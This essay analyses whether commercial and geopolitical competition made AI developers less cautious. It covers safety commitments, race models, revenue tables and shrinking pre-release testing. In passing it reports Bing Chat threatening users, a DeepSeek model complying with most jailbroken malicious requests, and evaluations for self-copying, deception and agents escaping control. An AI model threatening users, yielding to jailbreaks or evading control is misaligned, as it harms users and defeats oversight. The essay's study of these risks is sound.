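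The defences that stop people from tricking Claude into revealing company secrets probably also make it harder to get weapon instructions from it. But a company that advertises its safety also reminds buyers that its product might be dangerous, and Fortune (2026) suggested in August that Amodei's constant talk of risk might be part of the problem.

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a condition that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) cited this as a sign that choosing competitive power over safety may not win consumers. But a download chart only records a short burst of interest, and many of these people may have been taking sides in a political quarrel. The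 new users were also evidently not put off by Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready, about a week before Axios reported the surge.

The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be careful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and Kahn writes that it might have gone bankrupt if it had lost. But the incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and an accident would do $5 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the world $50 billion on average, but saves the developer at most $1 billion. If the precaution costs $10 billion, fear of lawsuits will not be enough to make the developer pay for it.

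Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus in which it warned that perhaps not even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little there about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it does show that they are the people the company has a legal duty to warn.

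Staff can also punish a careless employer by leaving, and a competitive market gives them somewhere else to go. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. But their departure also added another frontier developer, which makes the outcome worse in most of the race models.

Revenue can pay for safety research, and frontier models give researchers something realistic to study. Kahn reports that Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, so it presumably has more people working on safety than before. But those figures also include a growing number of salespeople and support engineers, so they don't show whether the share of staff working on safety rose.

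A company that can afford to be more cautious may still choose not to be. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, yet reads its prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei called in 2026 for the industry to pace itself, but Anthropic will not slow down alone, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI came to do the work of improving AI. According to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Amodei has admitted that balancing safety with commercial pressure is difficult, which it would be much less if customers fully rewarded caution.

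### Releasing systems step by step

OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release does not depend on customers wanting safety. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) develops it further. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If it did, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from earlier ones, and could at most practise by treating weak systems with far more caution than those systems seemed to need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. It now expects gradual progress, in which developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and so argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

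Public use can reveal faults that tests miss. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a team that tries 10,000 before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. After 10 million conversations with customers, the fault has almost certainly appeared, although someone still has to notice it. Amodei, who runs a rival company, agreed in his 2025 talk that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. He hoped to see early signs in model five if people were going to do something evil with "model six".

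The developer can limit the damage by increasing exposure gradually. OpenAI said in 2022 that it analysed risks before a release, started with a small group of users (GPT-3 began as a private beta) and studied pilots of new uses. If this works, a shorter wait before release does not necessarily mean less caution, because the developer may have moved some of its checking to the gradual rollout, where it learns more. Holding a system back for a long time also means that the public faces a bigger jump in capability when the next release comes.

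The argument for step-by-step release requires enough time between steps to learn from each, which a company in a close race may not have. Anthropic ran into this problem when it supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons. The results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

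Faults also have to appear while the stakes are low. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) is part of a series in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from AI, publishes the views of individual researchers. It objects that progress can be continuous and predictable but still too fast to manage. OpenAI itself expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the eventual change to be greater than the change from the 1500s to today. The response also rejects the idea that uncertainty is a reason to go ahead and learn by doing. It argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and that a company that wants to run one should first show that it won't.

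OpenAI does allow for this to some extent, since it may restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or release only tools the system has developed. So both sides accept that some systems should not be released to the public, but they disagree about how much evidence of danger a developer needs before withholding one.

Fortune (2025) reports a narrower complaint from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. He praised most of OpenAI's post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI now associates its caution over that model with an outdated theory, but that caution took the form of a staged release during 2019. A developer can evidently learn from use and still be very careful at every step.

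### Promises made too early

Some of the apparent loss of caution may be developers correcting early mistakes. Anthropic wrote its first framework when language models were little more than chat interfaces, and it left the safeguards for its highest danger levels largely undefined. Its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Once Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Withdrawing a promise of such safeguards does not necessarily mean that a company has become less careful.

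*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the revised policy by someone involved in it, adds that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and that people read them as more binding than they were. But the same defence says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer change its safety requirements in response to what rivals do. Inexperience and competition are therefore hard to separate here. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) described the revision as an acknowledgment that one company cannot keep its pledges when its rivals have no such constraints.

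Ignorance about safeguards is also a better explanation for why a company would change its promises than for why it would loosen them. Uncertainty can be a reason for a stricter rule, and Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had written about such policies before said the policies had always depended heavily on becoming regulation.

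### Washington and Beijing

The US government may have done more than rival companies to discourage caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities had replaced its risks as the driver of many political decisions, even though the real danger was closer than in 2023. The Trump administration advocated a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. David Sacks, then its AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win support for rules it could most easily follow.

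Some of the pressure on AI developers comes from government, and a company with no competitors would face it too. After the dispute over military use, President Trump announced that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court called the government's actions retaliatory in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told prospective investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

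Max Tegmark replies that the companies themselves stalled regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. A change of policy in 2025 also cannot explain anything that developers did earlier. And when a government merely stops asking for caution, companies still need their own reason to be less cautious. In the military dispute, the government went further and penalised Anthropic for a limit the company had set, but Anthropic refused to give way.

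Rivalry with China is harder to classify because it is a contest between states as well as companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The American government also has military reasons to stay ahead that would remain even if every American developer merged into one.

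Chinese developers have generally disclosed less about safety. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When a US government centre tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. American companies cannot count on a large lead. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of American frontier models at a lower cost.

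Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the export controls it favours would hold back its Chinese competitors. Sacks has suggested that the company uses safety concerns to shield its business, which Amodei denies. Moonshot is also a company, and the pressure Anthropic describes comes from a race, so some of the rivalry with China is the kind of competition Addison worried about, and the rest is rivalry between states.

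In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that this rivalry forces anyone to race. They first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They reply that proponents of racing underestimate the danger, which would also fall on the winner. Suppose that if one or both countries race, the higher risk of catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 2. A country that races alone then gets only 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. Racing is still the better response to a rival that is certain to race, since it gives 0 instead of −2. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find such certainty implausible, and they think cooperation and deterrence can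 influence what the rival does. Their argument is about what countries *should* do, so American developers may still have taken less care because they or their government believed that the race was unavoidable.

### Eagerness

Developers may also hurry because they want the benefits AI could bring. OpenAI writes that "almost any challenge facing humanity feels surmountable" with a sufficiently capable AGI. People who believe this have a reason to move fast even without a rival, because more people die of a disease each year its cure is delayed.

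Christiano roughly estimated how much this kind of motive matters in a 2018 podcast interview, while he was working at OpenAI. He called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, because people who would like to develop AI slowly can't do so while others go fast. But he added that most people care a lot about having nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody were competing. Without competition, he guessed, the problem might be about a third as large.

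The problem he meant was roughly that people might hand decisions over to AI systems that are not trying to do what people want. He was comparing the actual world with an imagined one in which nobody has to keep up with anyone else. His notion of competition included states, companies fighting over customers, and anyone else who could gain a larger share of the world's resources by developing technology faster. He was therefore not estimating how much of a decline in caution at AI companies has causes other than commercial competition, and he made his guess years before the events discussed here.

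The estimate favours the prediction, since it implies that about two-thirds of the problem would disappear without competition. But as in Gan's calculation, causes that strengthen each other can't be divided cleanly into separate shares. Companies compete to sell people the nicer things they want, so without that eagerness there would be far fewer customers and investors to compete for. Even if a third of the problem might remain without competition, much less than two-thirds might remain without eagerness.

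## How revenue and investment changed competition

Christiano also guessed at AI's revenue, which is much easier to check. In early 2023 he estimated that year's revenue from large, general-purpose deep learning systems at about $1 billion. He thought it was on course to reach $10 billion within two or three years, or sooner.

OpenAI alone passed that mark in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron published the figure from leaked audited accounts and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic was growing even faster, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Christiano's guess was about right for 2025 and much too low for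 2026.

### Revenue and spending

AI companies often announce their monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, which is easy to mistake for the revenue they booked over a year. The two differ widely when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave an annualized figure of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, over 50% more than the revenue OpenAI booked that year. The table lists the two measures separately.

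The capital expenditure in the table is the combined spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips. It includes assets they acquire through finance leases. The 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the earlier figures are approximate totals from the companies' quarterly results. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

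| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Revenue booked | Monthly revenue × 12, at year end unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | OpenAI about 1 | OpenAI 2; Anthropic 0.1 |
| 2024 | 250 | OpenAI about 3.7 | OpenAI 6; Anthropic 1 |
| 2025 | 410 | OpenAI 13.1; Anthropic about 2.5 (January to September) | OpenAI over 20; Anthropic about 9 |
| 2026 | 515 (January to September); 720–740 expected for the year | Anthropic 33.2 (January to September) | OpenAI 24 (March); Anthropic 68 (third-quarter revenue × 4) |

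In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They have given no total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry starts pacing itself. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

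The spending is beginning to strain even these companies. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it could not quickly return to its 2023 level of spending.

Christiano proposed a way to use such revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff expects AI's yearly earnings to stop growing somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion until the takeoff begins, and thinks the stopping point is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Earnings of $1 billion a year are two steps up, so they rule out a third of the fast-takeoff scenarios. A believer in slow takeoff expected earnings to pass that level anyway, so the odds of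 slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, the total increase should be a factor of 3. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue would on its own give a factor of about 2.8.

Byrnes rejected this calculation because his belief in fast takeoff did not commit him to any estimate of what weaker systems would earn. He argued that almost anyone could have predicted a billion dollars, since people were already spending about $60 billion a year on translation. He also thought that AI of the present kind might become about as important as the internet and then level off, and that a takeoff would require something quite different. Nothing in the table contradicts him. Christiano himself expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, more than a hundred times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now.

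The first part of the prediction holds whichever side of this argument is right. AI improved gradually, and it earned enough money to change what companies and investors did.

### How close the rivals are

Heavy spending does not prove that rivalry is intense. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when companies can improve their product by spending more in advance, a bigger market does not necessarily attract more competitors. The leaders may instead spend more, which makes entry more expensive for everyone else. If AI works like this, rising revenue could leave a few large companies facing little threat from newcomers.

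The leading group of AI developers has stayed small. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the leaders in 2023 and still make the strongest public models in December 2026. Several start-ups that hoped to join them gave up. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection in 2024, and Amazon did much the same with Adept. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a model near the front within two years, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have followed a few months behind the leaders. More companies did join the competition, as predicted, but they hardly enlarged the leading group.

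The leading models are much closer in performance than they used to be. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed first on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI have all held first place since. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the gap between the best and the tenth-best model on the site shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, and that only 0.7% separated the top two.

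On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record, held by an OpenAI model, was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead was roughly four months. By 17 November, Epoch had reported that OpenAI's next model roughly tied Fable 5.2. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with such a small advantage can take very few precautions without losing its lead.

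Developers also release models more often. Anthropic released Claude 3 almost eight months after Claude 2, but in 2025 it released three versions of Opus, then its largest model, between May and November. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and between those dates Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. These intervals somewhat exaggerate the acceleration, because the recent updates were smaller than the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Companies may also hold a finished model until a rival releases one, so launches close together don't necessarily mean that either company rushed its work.

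Prices have fallen quickly as well. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one much steeper example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. Better chips and more efficient models would have reduced costs even without competition, but a company with no rivals could have kept more of the savings. Anthropic charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 at its release as it had for the previous version.

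Perhaps the most useful measure of competitive pressure is what happens to a company's revenue when its model falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 150% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but by only about 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz's explanation is that customers disliked three successive versions of Opus, had problems with how Fable retained their data, and were impressed by OpenAI's rival model, Astra. Some people also blamed the summer, and growth of 150% in three months was unlikely to last. But if Mowshowitz is even partly right, revenue depends strongly on having a better model than one's rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that dependence would make restraint harder to sustain.

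Some AI developers also have a financial stake in their rivals' success. Google competes with Anthropic but owns about 14% of it, according to the industry website The State of AI. Anthropic reportedly pays about $1.25 billion a month for computing power to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, an investor that sells AI products of its own. A company that profits when a rival does well has less reason to mind losing to it, and in Armstrong's model, lower enmity makes the race safer. However, these arrangements also give smaller developers the chips they need to stay in the race, and Google would still gain much more from its own success than from its share of Anthropic's.

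Overall, the second link held. The leading group is about as small as it was in 2023, but its members are closer together and overtake each other more often.

### When a rival's product changed the plan

Three episodes show companies reacting directly to a competitor. The public record mostly contains their statements about speed and has much less information about which dates they moved.

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not open it to the general public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. Later that month the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". In January 2023 the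 Times reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year and "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take when releasing them.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google had not previously given a date for releasing a chatbot, so nobody outside the company can say how many months earlier it released Bard because of ChatGPT. But Google had attributed its slowness to caution, and within weeks it was reconsidering how cautious to be. This episode is the best evidence of the three for the prediction.

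In January 2025 OpenAI faced new competition from DeepSeek, which released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and allowed anyone to download it. R1's performance was close to that of OpenAI's o1. A week later, as American technology shares fell sharply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January and a research agent on 2 February.

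OpenAI did not say which releases it had brought forward, and R1 may not have affected the timing of o3-mini. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would launch in a couple of weeks, and it did. R1 more clearly affected what OpenAI expected, since Altman said at the end of January that the company would have a smaller lead than in previous years.

The best documented change of plan came after Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal and The Information, Altman told staff on 1 December that OpenAI was in a "code red", had to improve ChatGPT, and would delay work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The reported delays did not include safety work, so OpenAI appears to have taken the resources from other commercial projects.

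GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned to release it later in the month, and the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. Even if the Verge was right and Simo was wrong, the code red brought the release forward by a few weeks at most. Altman said on the day of the launch that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than he had feared.

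### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It sent American regulators a confidential draft in June, but said it had not decided when to list and saw advantages in staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its 2026 accounts are therefore not public, and neither is anything it may have told regulators about the cost of safety.

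Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and hurt its revenue growth. As an example, it said it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It also warned that its views on safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

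General warnings like these are weak evidence about a company's behaviour. Lawyers list as many dangers as they can in a prospectus, because investors find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about. Anthropic's prospectus has about 90 pages of risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The disclosure about the delayed training run is more informative because it is a specific claim about the past, and a company can face legal penalties if such a claim is false. A month's delay is substantial when a four-month lead can disappear in eight days. However, a model is the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have had some reason to protect it from thieves even if it cared only about profit.

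Anthropic's governance structure, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), makes it difficult for shareholders to install profit-maximising executives, as Mauricio suggested they might. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. Delaware law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside investors cannot take control from them.

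Investors can still put pressure on a company that needs their money, and by November Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion was due within twelve months, while revenue over the same period would be about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

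Its profits are small by comparison. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains. (Its net loss for the first nine months, $104 billion, says little about the business, since $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.)

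These commitments could add to race pressure. If a company with few fixed costs loses some customers to a rival, it earns less, but one that owes $70 billion within a year may have to raise money on bad terms or break its contracts, so it has more reason to hurry out a better model. Anthropic did not face that choice in late 2026, because it had ample cash even before it sold any shares to the public. It also took on the commitments partly by choice, because it expected to grow, and a more cautious company could have signed fewer.

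### The fall in AI shares

In autumn 2026, investors became less willing to fund the AI boom. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to close about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

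Scarcer money could slow the race. Each generation of models needs more chips than the last, and if nobody will lend developers the money to buy them, the next generation will come later for everyone. But a delay would not in itself make developers more cautious, and companies that are short of money may also spend less on precautions, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Scarce funding may also make companies compete harder for the money that remains. When Anthropic began the process of going public in June, analysts argued that listing first could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two huge AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A company in that position has to look better than its rivals when investors choose, so a delayed model or a quarter of slow growth does more harm. Safety work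 that brings in no revenue would be an obvious place to cut spending.

Anthropic's offering is a poor test of either effect because Anthropic had no trouble raising money. Two weeks after the November fall, it sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34% above the sale price. Some professional investors thought the price was too high, but there were plenty of buyers. Investors had apparently become more selective about AI companies but were still willing to invest in them, which would favour the leaders and make falling behind more damaging.

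The large technology companies had not cut back much either. At the end of October they lowered the top of their combined spending forecast for 2026 by only $5 billion. The reduction came from Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms. But these forecasts came before the worst of the fall in share prices. The first real sign of whether scarcer capital is slowing the race will probably come in early 2027, since these companies usually announce their annual spending plans at the start of the year.

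## Whether testing before release became shorter or weaker

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, potential misuse and unwanted behaviour. The finished model earns nothing during this testing, so companies that overtake one another every few weeks have a reason to shorten the tests.

"Testing time" can mean the whole interval between the end of training and release, in which a developer tests the model, repairs it and tests it again. It can also mean the time an external evaluator has with the model, or the time spent on final checks of the version about to be released. Someone who compares the whole interval for an old model with the final checks on a new one will find a sharp drop even if testing has not changed.

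### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, with help from over 50 outside experts. One team of these experts, which later became METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, the team could not train the model further for a particular purpose (fine-tune it) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

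OpenAI also kept GPT-4 from the public for less than six months. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to its first users on 7 February 2023 and revealed five weeks later that it ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. Testers could have found this fault just by holding long conversations.

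Google opened Bard to the public 43 days after announcing it. About 80,000 employees helped to test it. Even if each spent only an hour, that is about 40 years of full-time work, so a short test can still involve a lot of work. But Bloomberg reported that employees had called Bard a "pathological liar" and begged Google not to launch it, and that the head of Google's AI ethics team had overruled her staff's risk assessment. She replied that she had passed the question to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment. If Bloomberg is right, Google's testing revealed problems and its managers released Bard anyway.

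Testing in later years looks much shorter if the starting point is GPT-4, which was tested for six months, but the drop looks much smaller if the starting point is Bing Chat or Bard.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One member of the testing team said a week had been enough, but that OpenAI was rethinking this way of working. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Other testing had started about ten weeks before the release, in early March, when more than 100 outside testers began trying to make GPT-4o misbehave, according to its system card.

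### The Financial Times investigation

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It relied on eight people, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI was about to release. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the sources said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was devoting less time and fewer resources to reducing risks. They blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the hurry "reckless" and said this was the time to be more cautious. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous abilities had been found only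 after two months.

The investigation also raised two complaints about the quality of the tests. One was that OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if misused, for instance by fine-tuning them on specialised biological data, but had done this only with older and weaker models. As The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

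The other complaint was that testers often examined an earlier version of a model (a checkpoint) while OpenAI kept developing it. A former technical employee called this bad practice. Later training can give a model new abilities or weaken its refusals, so a clean result for a checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It said there was no agreed procedure for things like fine-tuning, but it followed best practice and reported its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

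Eight witnesses are a fair number for an investigation based on anonymous sources, and OpenAI explained in its reply how it could test faster, which suggests that the tests had become shorter. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker, because six months was the whole interval between GPT-4's training and release, while "days" was how long some testers had with o3. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, almost four months before it released the model on 16 April. However, OpenAI later confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on reasoning puzzles, that the released o3 was a different model. This supports the complaint about checkpoints, at least for anyone who tested o3 that early.

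OpenAI later ran the kind of misuse test its critics had asked for. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and METR reviewed the method. OpenAI had a special reason to run this test, because anyone can download gpt-oss and fine-tune it.

### What outside evaluators say about their time

METR had about three weeks to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It called this a relatively short time and said it had tried o3 only with simple software for carrying out tasks, so the model would probably have performed better with more effort from METR.

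Companies other than OpenAI also gave outside evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators still usually get days rather than weeks. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. It also notes that some recent evaluators had more time and could read the model's reasoning.

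METR reported somewhat longer testing periods in 2026. Anthropic now releases its largest models in two forms, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 and, three weeks later, another ten to test Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

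METR finished its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and 47 days before it released Mythos 5.2. A developer can evidently test one model while launching another, so frequent releases don't prove that each model had only a few weeks of testing. But a model may change after early testing, and METR (2026) did not test the released version.

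Google has published less about testing dates. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named Apollo Research and the UK institute among those with early access but didn't say how long they had it. In early 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might get out of control. The study, which wasn't tied to a release, became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

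| Model and release | Reported time | What testers examined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 7 Feb 2023 | No comparable figure | Conversation and search | Microsoft's statements after launch |
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | Over 6 months from training to release | Misuse, harmful answers, self-copying | OpenAI's statement and system card |
| Bard, 21 Mar 2023 | 43 days from announcement to release | General use by staff | Google; anonymous employees |
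| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | About 1 week | Catastrophic risks | Anonymous employees |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Attempts by outsiders to make it misbehave | System card |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Safety and performance | Anonymous staff and testers |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | About 3 weeks | Software and research tasks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | Less than a week each for Apollo and the UK institute | Mainly unwanted behaviour | System card, cited by Charnock and colleagues |
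| Google's internal agents, Feb–Mar 2026 | 1 month, shared with three other companies | Risk of agents escaping control | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 10 business days | Ability to do AI research | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 10 business days | Five tasks, mostly long and difficult | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | Ended 47 days before release | Ability to do AI research | METR |
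| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 18 days from access to final report | Biological knowledge, safeguards | SecureBio |

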